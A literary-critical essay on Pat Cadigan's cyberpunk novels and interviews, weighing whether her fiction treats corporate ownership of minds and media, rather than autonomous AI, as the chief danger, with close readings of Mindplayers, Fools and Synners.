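# Pat Cadigan on corporate ownership of minds, media and machine intelligence

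## Pat Cadigan, her novels and her public comments on technology

Pat Cadigan (born 1953) is an American-born British science fiction writer. Her best-known novels are about machines that reach directly into a human mind and the people who make a living from them. She grew up in Fitchburg, Massachusetts, studied science fiction writing under the author James Gunn at the University of Kansas, then spent a decade as a writer and editor at the greeting-card company Hallmark. These details come from the biographical note to *Pat Cadigan*, an interview that the science fiction magazine Locus printed in November 2016. She moved to Britain in 1996 and became a citizen in late 2014.

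Cadigan's career began in short fiction. With Arnie Fenner, then her husband, she edited a small magazine called Shayol, which carried her first science fiction story in 1978, and by the early 1980s she was selling to the larger magazines. "Rock On" tied her name to cyberpunk. Its "sinners", short for synthesisers, supply rock and roll visions straight from the brain through implanted sockets. The novelist Bruce Sterling liked the story and put it into *Mirrorshades* (1986), an anthology meant to give an overview of cyberpunk. Cadigan was the only woman in the book, as Tanya Brown notes in a 2011 survey of her career for Strange Horizons. She had not been campaigning for inclusion. In *The Queen of Cyberpunk* (2019), she told Eby that she had a full-time job and a new baby, and that she signed the contract for another story, "Pretty Boy Crossover", the day after giving birth, by which time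 she had heard that she was a cyberpunk.

Cyberpunk is science fiction from the 1980s onward about computer networks, altered bodies and powerful companies, usually told from a street-level point of view. Sterling described it in 1986 as "a combination of lowlife and high tech". Cadigan told Christopher in *Pat Cadigan*, an interview from about 2018, that the writers did not set out to found a genre. The name came after they had been doing the work for some time, and she attributes the work to general unrest and a reaction against the old habits of science fiction. Big companies are common in cyberpunk, so a sinister corporation in a novel is, by itself, weak evidence of what its author fears most. What the corporation does in the story, and whether the harm would have happened without it, are better evidence.

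Cadigan's main works are five novels: *Mindplayers* (1987), *Synners* (1991), *Fools* (1992), *Tea from an Empty Cup* (1998) and *Dervish Is Digital* (2000). The last two are about Doré Konstantin, a detective who investigates crimes in virtual reality. *Synners* won the Arthur C. Clarke Award, a British prize for the best science fiction novel of the year, in 1992. *Fools* won it in 1995, after its British publication, and nobody else won twice until 2005. SF Encyclopedia's *Cadigan, Pat* calls the treatment of the mind in *Mindplayers* simplistic and reserves its praise for the two prize-winners.

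Several of these books grew out of shorter pieces. *Mindplayers* combines stories about a mindplayer named Deadpan Allie, a trained professional who enters clients' minds for therapy, art or other services. The middle of *Fools* was once a separate novella. Cadigan told Thornton (2018), in *Interview with Pat Cadigan*, that only *Synners* and *Dervish Is Digital* did not begin this way, although *Synners* borrows the character Gina from "Rock On". Cadigan wrote *Synners* between 1988 and 1990, when few people had a computer at home and the World Wide Web was not yet public.

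*Mindplayers* and *Fools* are set in the same imagined future, where a machine connected through the optic nerve puts one mind in direct contact with another. Its operators can record a memory or a whole personality, sell it and install it in somebody else. *Synners* is set in a different future, where surgeons implant sockets that carry signals into and out of the brain. An artist's mental images can pass through them straight into the computer network, along with whatever else is going on in the artist's brain.

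### The reading to be tested

Cadigan's fiction can be read as treating concentrated corporate control as the main danger and artificial intelligence acting alone as a lesser one. Both dangers need a definition.

Harm from control happens when whoever owns or commands a technology uses it in a way that hurts people. The machine does more or less what its makers built it to do, or it has a fault that its owner knows about and tolerates. Harm from an AI acting on its own happens when a program takes a damaging action that no owner ordered or wanted. A rough test is to imagine the same machine under a different owner. Control was the problem only if the harm goes away. Many cases will be mixed. For example, a company may rush out a system it does not understand, which then does damage that nobody at the company intended.

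The word "corporate" narrows the claim further, because police or thieves could also control a machine that gives access to people's minds. A novel might show a lot of harm from such control and still give only modest support to the view that companies are the main danger.

The science fiction novelist Gwyneth Jones gave an early statement of the corporate half. In a list of ten science fiction books by women for the Guardian in December 2003, she described *Synners* as an investigation of "the unholy marriage between digital technology and the profit motive", a phrase that Strange Horizons later repeated. The description is a single line with no supporting argument, and Jones objects to the combination without saying that the technology is blameless. *A Cyberpunk Blueprint for Hollywood’s AI Dreams* (Hewitt, 2026) develops much the same idea at length, comparing the entertainment company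 in *Synners* with film studios that now hope to cut costs by having AI tools do the work of crews. Hewitt makes this comparison himself and does not attribute it to Cadigan.

The SF Encyclopedia, a standard reference work, offers an alternative to the corporate reading of *Synners*. Its entry treats the novel as an early story of "interface disease", in which computer viruses that pass for AIs begin to kill people and break up their identities. The entry also notes a hint that the whole system may fail through "its own internal imbalances", and it discusses the novel without mentioning a company.

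### What Cadigan has said herself

Cadigan joked in the 2016 Locus interview that people always ask where their flying car is, but that was never the future on offer: "We promised you a dark technological dystopia. How do you like it?" She repeated the joke almost unchanged on 26 October 2022, in a conversation with Mason before an audience at the Science Museum in London (*Visions of the Future w/ Pat Cadigan*). She admitted that same evening that *Mindplayers* does have flying cars, and that she kept them in a second novel set in the same world for sentimental reasons. In the joke she calls the dystopia technological, but she doesn't blame companies or AI for it.

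In the examples she went on to give in 2016, Cadigan blamed both companies and their customers. For companies, she cited the loyalty card, which rewards shoppers for sticking to a brand while recording what they buy. But she introduced it by saying "We've given up a lot of privacy for the sake of convenience", which attributes the loss to customers, including herself. She said she laughs at anyone who complains about privacy and has a Facebook account, and she thinks people who post holiday photographs while they are away are inviting burglars. Her own rule is to put nothing online that she would not hang on a sheet from the front of her house. Her view is close to saying that people freely accept a bad bargain. She acknowledged that things seem less real to many people when they are only typing them on a screen, but she did not discuss whether customers can see the terms of the bargain or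 could refuse them.

She had made the same point in 2011 at Virtual Futures, a 1990s conference that the University of Warwick revived on 18 and 19 June of that year. Strange Horizons quotes her there on giving up privacy for convenience, in nearly the words she used to Locus five years later. She structured the talk like a web-browsing session, moving from one photograph to the next. According to Virtual Futures' *What Happened to Our Future?*, much of it concerned the fear of missing out that social networks stir up, which she considered close to paranoia. She also said, "We now live in a surveillance society and there's no going back." In her account, the turning point was the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, the day an American reissue of her second novel appeared. Governments' reaction to terrorism and people's taste for watching one another (she observed that Big Brother is now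 a game show) did more to create the surveillance society she described than any company's business plan.

The most direct evidence comes from an email exchange in September 2018, in which Eby more or less put the corporate reading to Cadigan. He wrote that in "Rock On" and *Synners* megacorporations sell the public what synthesisers imagine, and asked whether she saw a connection with "data extractivism", the way Google and Facebook profit from their users' searches and likes. Cadigan had never heard the term and was not impressed by it. She replied that good record shops used to recommend albums based on what other listeners liked, and that "consumers have always provided data for companies", though there is more of it now. Her answer complicates any attempt to present her as a critic of Silicon Valley, but she addressed only the data part of Eby's question and wrote nothing about the company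 in her own novel or what it does to the artists who work for it.

Cadigan does not always attribute surveillance to profit or the state. In late 2018, she told Thornton about a novel in progress set in space habitats, where everyone is watched at all times and expects to be. They are watched because of life support. Anyone who enters a room breathes someone else's air, and the people who built the habitats were in danger whenever no one was keeping track of them. She added that she did not like everything about that society.

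In her interview with Christopher, Cadigan gave an explanation that fits neither half of the reading. She called herself an "end-user" rather than a scientist or technologist, the customer who always gets the faulty monitor or the shopping trolley with the wobbly wheel. She said she writes about "how to cope in a world full of faulty equipment and unintended consequences". On this view, a machine with no greedy owner and no will of its own can still ruin someone's life by breaking or by working in a way that nobody thought through.

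In the same conversation, Cadigan did mention companies when she explained her interest in memory and identity. As late as 1978, she could not get maternity cover through her employer's health insurance because she was single, and insurers commonly refused to pay for births outside marriage. In both cases, firms were deciding what kind of life a woman should lead, but Cadigan drew a wider conclusion, that "society has always been trying to tell me who I am."

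She speaks of *Synners* in similar terms. Asked at the Science Museum in 2022 whether science fiction writers bear some responsibility for the present, she pleaded "not guilty". She told Mason that the novel commented on where people would end up if they carried the mindset of the time into the future. Everyone shares such a mindset, including executives. In an undated interview with the staff of the website Cyberpunks, *An Interview With Cyberpunk Legend Pat Cadigan*, she expressed the same idea in its most general form. As a child of the first generation to grow up with mass media, she could see that "people made technology and then technology changed society".

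Support for the corporate reading has to come from what happens in the fiction, because the interviews are not enough to support it. They don't refute it either, since novelists often put into a book what they never stress in interviews, and most of these remarks date from twenty years or more after the novels.

There is little record of Cadigan's views on present-day AI. She has been a guest several times on the Plutopia News Network podcast, where AI was among the subjects. The notes to Plutopia News Network's *Pat Cadigan* (18 December 2023) list artificial intelligence as a topic, but the passage they quote is about why she would make a hopeless screenwriter. For an episode from the first half of 2025, Plutopia News Network wrote that she reflected on how cyberpunk had passed from fiction into reality, "particularly in the realms of corporate control, surveillance, and digital culture".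 This doesn't establish that she endorses the corporate reading, because the wording is the hosts' and the words they quote from her concern the origins of the movement. The notes to another 2025 Plutopia episode mention AI and copyright, misinformation and deepfakes, but also don't give her opinion. Her more recent conversation with Ryan, from 2025 or early 2026, is about women in science fiction and does not mention AI.

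Cadigan's novels are weak evidence of what she thinks about programs that generate video on request. She finished *Synners* in 1990, and she told Thornton in 2018 that she would not write it now because so much has changed. The same interview contains her clearest comment on how she handles machine intelligence in fiction. Some readers had complained that her story "AI and the Trolley Problem", published that year, simply stopped. She answered that she had deliberately left its many questions open, since she does not have all the answers and the ones she has "won't fit everyone".

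## Licensed mind-work and the sale of memories in Mindplayers and Fools

At the start of *Mindplayers*, Alexandra Haas, known as Allie, takes a dare from her friend Jerry Wirerammer, who mostly deals in bootleg drugs, and puts on a faulty "madcap", a helmet meant to induce a short psychosis and then end it. In the opening chapter, which BingeBooks' *Mindplayers* listing reproduces, the helmet numbs her, runs connections under her eyelids to the optic nerve and changes her brain chemistry. She becomes convinced that a machine on the roof is beaming thoughts at her, and she still believes this after an alarm sounds and the helmet flushes out its chemicals and disconnects. Jerry leaves her at a "dry-cleaner", an emergency clinic for minds.

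The madcap is an experimental model that Jerry, a petty thief, took from somebody's back room, and it has no restore setting. Nobody meant to hurt Allie. The makers had not put the helmet on sale, and Jerry brought it to her as a treat. The helmet would have driven her mad whoever owned it. This is the "faulty equipment" that Cadigan talks about in interviews.

Once Allie is sane, the Brain Police arrest her. They investigate crimes committed on or with minds, and *Get Out of My Head* (charlesdee, 2012) calls them "a branch of the civil service as threatening as their name". They photograph her naked, inside and out, and open a file. While it is active, she cannot spend any credit or enter her own building without alerting the authorities. Her lawyer, Paolo Segretti, is also her "reality affixer", so he must enter her mind and fix her sense of what is real. Allie says she knows perfectly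 well what reality she is in, and asks how his visit differs from mindrape, which is a crime. He is offended, but answers that the law requires it.

Segretti has also noticed from Allie's readings that she stores a great deal of information in parts of the brain where most people keep only what they have lived through. The authorities offer her a choice between prison and training as a mindplayer, and she goes to J. Walter Tech, the best school in the field. Beth, a reviewer on Goodreads' *Mindplayers* page, explains that Allie owes a public debt and must train and then work as a mindplayer until she has paid it off. Fraser Simons, reviewing the book on the same site, reads this politically. "There is no 'evil' corporation. It's just the state", he writes, arguing that the state examines Allie, finds her brain chemistry valuable and turns her into a commodity. His description fits her sentence,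 although she ends up with a career she is good at.

### What a licence permits

Allie says her offence is being crazy without a licence. Psychosis is a legal product in her city, sold by licensed dealers, and Jerry is in trouble because he isn't one of them. Customers can hold a licence too. On the way to Segretti's office, Allie and Segretti pass a man selling paranoia on a corner, who runs when he sees Segretti. The man lost his licence for selling his own fears and insecurities, but he is still in business. Segretti explains that a proper neurosis peddler works with the client's own material and does not impose his state of mind on anyone else. The licensing system therefore reflects a professional ethic.

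The same street has a branch of Power People, a chain that rents out personas, the recorded personalities that customers have installed in themselves. Power People advertises 57 local outlets and more than 1,000 personas, and its window display includes licensed likenesses of this month's biggest star and last month's. Segretti cheerfully defends the business, saying that people who are unhappy with themselves get to be somebody else for a while, and that actors who license their personalities are doing what actors have always done when they endorse clothes or drugs. The critic Fekete, in Science Fiction Studies, cites Cadigan's franchised personalities as an example of how cyberpunk makes the merging of people and technology banal, and Segretti's sales talk fits that description.

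Allie finds franchised people creepier than the Brain Police. Her parents applied for personas the day franchising became legal, and when she last saw them she still didn't know who they were. She mentions this only in passing, but it is a serious loss, and it resulted from a legal purchase by two willing adults.

*Mindplayers* best supports the corporate reading through Power People, particularly in how the company treats Jerry. According to Tom, another Goodreads reviewer, Jerry licenses his mind to the company, then sells bootleg copies of himself because the money is better. The company examines him whenever it renews its recording, so he has to keep erasing his own memory to hide the sales. Because he has sold the rights to his personality, he can now pirate himself, and he is damaging his mind to conceal it. No ordinary record label has the power to look inside a supplier's head. But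 the trouble comes from the contract more than from the size of the chain. A single shop with the same terms and the same right of inspection would put Jerry in the same position.

### A dead poet under contract

Allie's own employer is a much smaller business, an agency run by Nelson Nelson. He appears in "Nearly Departed", a 1983 story that was one of those behind the novel and has been reprinted in the magazine Lightspeed. In the story, Nelson tells Allie to enter the mind of Kitta Wren, a poet who died the day before. Allie is a pathosfinder, a mindplayer who helps artists reach the feelings they work from, and she has only ever treated the living. When she tells him that she doesn't rob graves, he asks whether she wants to go on working for him.

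Wren signed a postmortem art contract, which allows a mindplayer to search her preserved brain for unfinished work. Somebody appears to have disembowelled her, so the Brain Police want to search her brain too. They have to wait because their technique tends to wipe a mind clean, which would destroy any poetry left in it. In this one case, a private contract delays the same police who could force their way into Allie's mind because she wore a stolen helmet for two minutes.

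The brain hangs in a canister of fluid, where a machine keeps a minimum of neurons firing. Inside Wren's mind, Allie finds abandoned lines about rain and half-formed images. She also finds the memory of Wren's death, which shows that there was no murderer. During a psychosis, Wren hallucinated a crowd demanding a show and tore herself open, apparently with a little telekinesis. The mind then fastens on Allie, the only consciousness available to it, and begins to use her to come back to life. Allie breaks up its image of Wren, gets out and switches off the machine.

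Everyone involved sues, and Wren's manager, who thinks none of the recovered fragments was worth the effort, accuses Allie of killing the poet a second time. The morgue's postmortem supervisor is angry because he had hoped to go in after her and sell the manager whatever she missed. Nelson backs Allie, the parties settle out of court, and he prepares to doctor the recording he has been making of her confession. She thinks she would have had to sign over her next thirty years' salary to Nelson if the laboratory had not supported her account of the brain's decay. None of these people runs anything large, but they still produce an ugly scramble over a dead woman's thoughts, and Wren had agreed to the search in advance.

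Wren's case also reflects poorly on licensing. At nineteen she got a psychomimic's licence, which made it legal for her to be psychotic, and she spent the next five years almost continuously mad. She remained a customer in good standing under the same system that treated Allie as a criminal. Nobody seems to have known about the week-old schizophrenia that killed her. Allie concludes that Wren should not have been buying psychoses at all, because she was disturbed enough already.

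The SF Encyclopedia criticizes *Mindplayers* for its simplistic picture of the mind as a series of inner dramas that a healer with the right equipment can enter and put right. Roger Zelazny's *The Dream Master* had examined the same idea much more harshly in 1966, and according to the entry, Cadigan added only a "can-do" outlook twenty years later. An introduction to three of her novels, in BingeBooks' listing for the *Pat Cadigan SF Gateway Omnibus*, condenses the entry but is kinder, and treats the idea as ahead of its time.

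The complaint bears on control, although the entry doesn't make the connection. If a clinic can undo most of the damage, it matters less who owns the machines. A dry-cleaner cures Allie in the first chapter, and after the lawsuits she books another cleaning in case any of Wren has stayed with her. *Mindplayers* does contain one injury that no clinic can reverse. At J. Walter Tech, Allie meets a man whose mind is only two hours old, because thieves have taken the previous one. Cadigan built much of *Fools* around that crime.

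### How the trade works in Fools

SF Reviews' *Fools* (2001) places the novel a few years after *Mindplayers*. The legal trade works much as before. An actor licenses a persona to a franchiser, who sells it to the public, and buyers have it installed and go about as a version of somebody famous. *Fools* opens at what Marva, a Method actress, takes to be her launch party. According to McAuley's *Pat Cadigan's FOOLS*, she believes she has licensed her persona and become Famous. Actors in this world also build complete personalities for their parts and run them in their own heads while performing.

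A crowd of smaller dealers operates below the franchisers, many of them in a rough district called the Downs. They sell moods and single memories, and they wipe memories that customers want to lose. Their best customers are memory junkies, who get high on other people's experiences. In "Fool to Believe", the 1990 novella that became the middle part of *Fools*, customers at a place called Monkey Shock have memories zapped into them electrically.

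Much of the stock is stolen. A mindsuck is the theft of a whole mind through the optic nerve, and the word also refers to the victim. The body survives and is quarantined while a new personality forms in it. This personality is sometimes quite like the old one, but usually it is not very similar. In a passage quoted by the blog 0tralala, the narrator says that biologists and behaviourists are still arguing about why. Patrick Stuart writes on the Goodreads page for *Fools* that the law treats the new personality as a different person, who is not responsible for what the previous one did.

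Speculiction's *Review of Fools by Pat Cadigan* (2015) quotes the narrator's account of what a chop shop would do to Sovay, an actor whose mind has gone missing. A stolen mind does not keep well in an improvised container, so the thieves would have to work fast. They would dig out his memories crudely, flush away any that would identify him and sell what was left of his talent. Scraps of Sovay would still cling to the merchandise, but "people who buy from suckers don't fuss about a few phantoms". According to Writing Atlas' plot summary, *Fool to Believe*, the pieces of Sovay turn out to be characters he once played, which try to take over the people who bought them.

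The escort service gets memories more quietly. It helps people kill themselves inside a virtual reality of their choosing, and its escorts collect any useful memories when the client's mind goes for recycling. Marceline works there for a gangster named Bateau. She is a memory junkie, and the job feeds her habit. The clients have agreed to die, but Bateau's business profits from their deaths, so an escort seems unlikely to talk anyone out of it.

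### Three people in one head

Marva, Marceline and a police officer end up sharing one head through a series of accidents. The Brain Police had placed an undercover persona deep inside Marva for an operation against a ring of personality bootleggers. She discovered the persona when she linked minds with Sovay, and went to Marceline's escort service to get rid of it. According to McAuley, who spells her name Marna, her personality bled into Marceline's there and the police persona crossed over with it. The woman at the party is therefore a copy of Marva running in Marceline's body. Marceline has lost a week of her life and doesn't know why people are chasing her, and the officer still means to finish the mission.

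Each personality believes the body is hers and narrates in the first person. Cadigan gives each one its own typeface, and McCarn, in *WoGF Review*, found that verbal habits such as "Migod!" also helped tell them apart until the voices became familiar. Some electronic editions drop the typefaces, and one Goodreads reader who read the book on a Kindle finished it unable to say what had happened.

In "Fool to Believe" the police do the same thing to one of their own. Mersine, a Brain Police officer, is looking for Sovay's mind, and her superiors implant a second personality, or "imp", in her as cover. The imp is Marya, a memory junkie with a believable reason to ask around the Downs. A blow or a code word can switch between the two. SFF Remembrance, a review blog, points out that Mersine narrates in the past tense and Marya in the present. The people behind the theft are holding Sovay's mind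 for ransom, and his wife Rowan will give up anything or anyone to get it back. The captors try to wipe Mersine and Marya and put a reassembled Sovay in the empty head, until other officers break in. Mersine then learns that she was not the body's original owner either. According to Writing Atlas' summary, the original owner was an actress called Marceline. Marya ends up in charge and leaves the force.

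Marya is a person a government department invented for a job. She has a false past and at first doesn't know it is false. In these scenes the police implant minds in people, while the bootleggers who cut up Sovay, though crueller, remove them.

### Concentrated ownership, or minds as property

Neither novel has a dominant corporation like Diversifications, the entertainment company in *Synners*. Simons makes this point about both books and says that *Fools* has no giant corporation oppressing the poor. The biggest company in either book is a chain of shops that rents out celebrities. Strange Horizons describes *Fools* as being about the new ways in which people, rather than corporations, can steal from and exploit one another, and those people include Bateau, Marceline and the chop-shop crew.

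Sovay's captors take him to pieces in the Downs, where ownership is about as scattered as it could be, so breaking up Power People into fifty-seven independent shops would not have saved him. The corporate reading can still reasonably explain where the demand comes from. Franchisers first created the legal market for personalities and made it respectable, and the thieves supply the same customers more cheaply. Allie's unease about franchised people suggests that Cadigan saw some truth in this explanation, but it does not show that concentrated ownership is the problem.

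In all these cases, somebody can own a mind or part of one. Once talent has a price, it is worth stealing, and a manager can go to court over what a mindplayer did to a dead client. Beth admired the regulation in *Mindplayers* and thought it perfectly reasonable in a world where thieves can copy a person's whole consciousness and sell it to the highest bidder. She was also glad that the setting was not a "corporatized dystopia". But the regulations allow the market to continue and only determine who may trade in it.

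Property rights can also protect people's minds, which is a good objection to blaming property. Sovay's kidnapping is a crime because his mind belongs to him, and Wren could decide what happened to hers because she had the right to sign it away. On this view, the remedy is stronger rights and honest consent. But Allie's parents and Jerry consented, and things went badly for them without any theft or monopoly. A right to sell one's own personality is unusual because there may be nobody left after the sale who can regret it.

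The property explanation does not fit the Brain Police. Segretti needs only legal authority to enter Allie's mind, and he never claims to own it. The department that planted a persona in Marva wanted information about bootleggers and had nothing to sell. A ban on buying and selling minds would close the franchisers and might ruin the chop shops, but the police would keep their equipment and their powers. So property accounts for more of the harm in these two books than corporate concentration does, and the state accounts for much of the rest.

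Some of the trouble in *Fools* is outside anyone's control. No superior ordered the police persona to cross into Marceline, and nobody who bought a piece of Sovay's talent wanted a character from one of his plays fighting for the use of their body. These personas run on human brains and come from human memories, so they are not artificial intelligences in the usual sense, but they are manufactured minds doing things their makers did not intend. Stuart describes one as having more will to live than the person who created it, and he reads the novel's ending as raising the prospect of a rogue police persona that has spread into everyone's head.

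## How a company takes over artists and brain implants in Synners

Cadigan took the character Gina in *Synners* from her earlier story "Rock On" (1985, though some sources say 1984). Gina, who narrates the story, is a little over forty and works as a "sinner", combining what a group of musicians separately imagine into one vision that machines can record for sale. The musicians no longer have to tour or even play instruments. Gina has walked out on her employer, a Californian star called Man-O-War, because she would rather jump around all night to an unknown bar band, and he has offered a reward for her.

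A minor band called Misbegotten recognises her in a Boston breakfast bar. They remind her that she is still under contract, and offer to buy Man-O-War out or sue on her behalf. When she says she is finished with the work, they knock her out, carry her off and plug her in. She calls this rape, though she wonders whether the word fits when she knows she will like it. The recording is good enough for the technicians to rush it into distribution. She refuses a second session, so they pour soup down her throat, inject her and carry her back to the machine.

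Man-O-War gets Gina back by buying the band Misbegotten. His conglomerate began the deal as soon as the band's first tape came out and closed it by the third. When the band protests that Gina belongs to them, he can therefore reply that they belong to him. He sweetly asks Gina whether she wants to press charges, then has his staff take her home against her will.

Gina is no better off with one owner than with the other, and she tells Man-O-War that she doesn't want to do this work for him "or anyone". The small, hungry band behaves at least as badly as the conglomerate. But the conglomerate can buy whoever takes her in, so she can't escape it.

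In "Pretty Boy Crossover" (1986), which Shurin (2023) reprinted in *The Big Book of Cyberpunk*, recruiters at a nightclub invite good-looking teenagers to become "Self-Aware Data", minds that perform on video screens and can never return to a body. The sixteen-year-old hero has already lost his friend Bobby to the process, but he turns the recruiters down. Nobody stops him from leaving, and he walks home delighted to be the one they didn't get.

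### Buying the artists with the invention

Gina reappears in *Synners*, where she lives in Los Angeles and does not yet have sockets. According to SF Reviews' *Synners* (2001), she, Visual Mark and a colleague called the Beater started making rock videos together about twenty years earlier, but have partied too hard since then to be much of a team. *Review of 'Synners'* (2019) notes that Diversifications has recently taken over their video company, EyeTraxx. When the novel opens, Gina is searching a derelict stretch of beach for Mark, hoping to sober him up for what she calls his "corporate debut" two days later.

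Wilbur (1995), in *"Cyberpunks" to Synners*, explains that Diversifications bought the video house to control a new process for taking videos directly from an artist's mind. On this account, Gina and Mark came with the purchase, much as the earlier Gina came with Misbegotten.

The academic article *Resilient Cyborgs* describes the company's right over the sockets as a patent, while Meyers (2019), in *Synners by Pat Cadigan*, calls it a copyright. A patent is more likely, since medical devices are usually patented. Either way, Diversifications now controls both a way of getting pictures out of people's heads and some of the artists best able to produce them.

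According to SF Reviews, the technology came from Dr Lindel Joslin, not the company. She has found a way to tap directly into the brain and needs people to try it on, while the company needs a product, so both have reasons to hurry. Joslin would presumably have wanted subjects whoever was paying.

### How sockets work and why the artists go first

Brain implants are already common in the novel. Doctors use them to treat lesions and psychiatric illness. Illegal clinics, known as "feel-good mills", will put them into anybody whose insurer pays, and they do a lot of harm without Diversifications' involvement. A depressed young man named Jones has implants that restart his body a minute or two after he kills himself, and he has become addicted to dying. In the opening chapters, which BingeBooks' *Synners* reproduces, the police bring all of a clinic's doctors and patients before a judge in the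 middle of the night.

Unlike these implants, sockets also carry signals out. Cadigan (1991) describes them in a scene where Art Fish, a self-aware program, shows a damaged diagram to Sam, a teenage hacker. The diagram shows eight sockets at separate points on the cortex. Each has a web of filaments spreading from it and a channel wide enough for a pronged plug. Sam takes them for medical implants and can't see why an entertainment company would want any. Art tells her that the company is going to make rock videos, "to start with".

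The organic sockets create new pathways and alter the surrounding brain tissue. According to *Resilient Cyborgs*, these changes affect basic emotions as well as sight and hearing. After the operation, one patient looks in a bathroom mirror and sees the "same old head, only now it had eight holes in it". He also has a small menu of commands for handling the images inside his head.

A customer with sockets can receive an artist's mental images as what the company's people call a waking dream, closer to real experience than to video. Artist and customer both need surgery first, but customers would have little reason to pay for it if there were nothing to watch afterwards. Meyers explains that Diversifications therefore implants Mark and Gina immediately, to have "product ready" when the first customers come round. Mark is the first subject because scans of his brain show an unusually visual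 imagination.

Diversifications tests its brain implants on a few people before selling them to many, as a careful company would, but it has chosen those people for what they can produce. Their surgery is part of the preparations for a launch, and if all goes well, the company will have a film to sell.

### Keely and Gabe

Keely, a young hacker who lives with Jones, comes across Mark's brain scan and the plans for his sockets while hacking into other people's systems. He sends the encrypted files to Sam and disappears, leaving Jones a scrambled note containing the words "dive, dive". People call Diversifications "the Dive". The courts have handed Keely to Diversifications, the company whose secrets he found, under threat of prison if he refuses.

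Diversifications keeps Keely, a witness against the company, drugged on a "chemical leash" and makes him hack for it. Keely sums up his captivity: "He could pee, or he could kill himself, those were the choices."

One of the people Keely has to spy on is Gabe Ludovic, Sam's father. Gabe is supposed to make commercials in the Entertainment Division, but he spends much of the working day in a headset and a full-body sensor suit, having adventures in an old simulation called House of the Headhunters with two companions, Marly and Caritha. Gabe's boss, Manny Rivera, catches him with Keely's unwilling help and lets him keep his job on condition that he gets sockets.

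Most employers would object to what Gabe has been doing, and many would dismiss him for it, but Manny uses it to get his consent to brain surgery. Gabe could still resign, so *Resilient Cyborgs* goes slightly too far in saying the company forces him to have the operation. But he is in no state to bargain. His wife has told him she is leaving and selling the house, his daughter has already moved out, and he has trouble telling his simulation from the rest of his life. He hears Marly's voice in his head even when he is not plugged in.

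Marly and Caritha are B-movie types that Gabe has developed into distinct personalities over years of private use. For much of the novel he fears losing his job because he made them from images that somebody else owns. When Manny finds them, he instead plans to sell them on the mass market, and Gabe feels betrayed. Copyright protects the owner of the original images and gives Gabe no say over the two characters he knows best. Because he made them at work, he would probably have a poor case even if he had used nobody else's images.

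This is the closest *Synners* comes to the trade in personas in *Mindplayers*, except that Marly and Caritha are invented characters and Gabe never offered them for sale. Diversifications wants both Gabe's private daydream and Mark's imagination because someone else has already done all or nearly all of the work.

### Why it is hard to refuse

Glenn (2019), in *Diamond Age 75 (26)*, describes Gina, Mark and Gabe as "middle-aged virtual-reality creatives". Their age affects how free they are, because they have spent decades in an industry that is now changing its equipment. Once the best videos come through sockets, an artist who refuses them is offering an older and slower product. Manny openly threatens Gabe, but the market would have put some of the same pressure on him anyway.

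Gina's court fines also make it hard for her to leave her job. While waiting her turn in night court, she works out what she is likely to owe for attending a "hit-and-run", an illegal party set up quickly in a public place. She expects to pay 50 or 100 for the party, another 100 for possessing drugs and perhaps 200 for everything else, including running from the police. The fines will take all the money she has, and the court will take the rest from her wages, as it has done before, though she doesn't much care.

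The law harms Keely more directly. The clinic that Gina watches in court is charged with "unlawful congress with a machine", and the judge has to ask the prosecutor what that means. Keely becomes state's evidence in a case on the same charge, and through that case ends up in the company's hands. An offence vague enough to puzzle a judge is useful to anyone with influence over the prosecution. *That's What I Want* (Nicoll, 2022) describes a corporation that has mastered the legal and political systems and so removed the rules that might have restrained it. The courts are busy enough to sit all night, but they do not protect Keely from Diversifications.

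The public gets its news, entertainment and advertising through a single commercial channel, the dataline. Sixty per cent of new programming is some kind of porn, a word that in this future also covers food, poverty, war and disasters. Wilbur treats these porn channels as specialised news services, each so concentrated that it has a pornographic effect. Gabe is closer to a dataline presenter, a licensed likeness named Melody Cruz, than to his own family, and even she complains about having licensed herself. One character says the whole system keeps people "confused and in the dark".

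The dataline makes refusal difficult. Someone deciding whether to buy sockets will hear about them mostly through the dataline, which also sells entertainment. An artist who dislikes Diversifications can leave, but still has to reach an audience through the dataline. The critic Anne Balsamo, quoted in *Resilient Cyborgs*, describes the novel's characters as people "for whom disconnection from the information economy is not an option".

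Some people partly escape. Sam left home at sixteen, and her friends live on or around the Mimosa, the ruined beach district where Gina goes looking for Mark. They pass stolen information to one another, and Meyers compares them to a family and finds their world much warmer than the company's. But they live among addicts and people asleep under piers, and they have to worry about arrest. They also still depend on the information economy, since they do hacking jobs in return for sealed packets of food.

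### "Change for the machines"

The phrase "change for the machines" starts as a question about coins, which Gabe asks Mark in front of a vending machine. Cadigan repeats it through the book until it means that people alter themselves to suit their equipment. The publisher's description on BingeBooks presents this as a simple bargain in which readers can change to suit the machines, and "all it costs you is your freedom, and your humanity".

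Gina accepts the sockets reluctantly, then finds that she likes working with them. She is inside the music, the pictures come as soon as she thinks of them, and she can hardly remember having worked any other way. Later, two musicians play her a piece when she has no machine to plug into. The images rise in her mind as usual but cannot get out, and they build up until she thinks her head will explode and she races off to find her equipment.

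By this stage Gina plugs in because the operation has given her a need that only a machine can satisfy, not because a contract or court order makes her. The sockets could have this effect on her whoever owned them, but Diversifications had her implanted to meet a production schedule. A worker who feels ill when she isn't working is convenient for an employer, whether or not anybody planned it.

Mark thinks the phrase is backwards. As he sees it, the machines have finally changed for him, and he is doing what he has always done. He has a long history of drug use and an imagination that other people find overwhelming, and for years he has wanted to be rid of his body, which he calls "meat-jail". Meyers writes that sockets are the opportunity Mark has waited for all his life.

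Mark is not a victim in the way that Keely is, because he would very likely have accepted sockets from Joslin even with no company involved. But his eagerness does not settle whether he should have had them. Gina was searching the beach for him because he could not be trusted to arrive sober for a business meeting. A doctor with nothing to sell might have asked him more questions, but his employer stood to gain from taking his enthusiasm at face value.

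Gabe, who works for Diversifications, is lazy, frightened and rather likeable. Until Manny catches him, he helps to make the advertising that the company depends on. Middle managers and salaried copywriters rarely get much space in cyberpunk novels, but Cadigan gives Gabe so many pages that it is difficult to think of the corporation as a single villain. Manny does most of the bullying, and many of his colleagues are presumably just doing their jobs.

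If sockets had belonged to a small firm run by the Beater, Mark would still have plugged himself in, and Gina might well have followed to keep an eye on him. It is less clear what would have happened to Gabe, since a small firm can also have a bullying manager. Keely would almost certainly have been better off. Few small firms could persuade a court to give them a prisoner, or buy a rival's artists and the rights to a new kind of surgery at the same time. Concentrated power therefore accounts for more of the harm in *Synners* than in *Mindplayers* or *Fools*, even before the sockets go on sale to the public. Diversifications can pressure its employees into surgery, but the sockets sell very well to the public because customers want what Mark has.

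### The Konstantin novels

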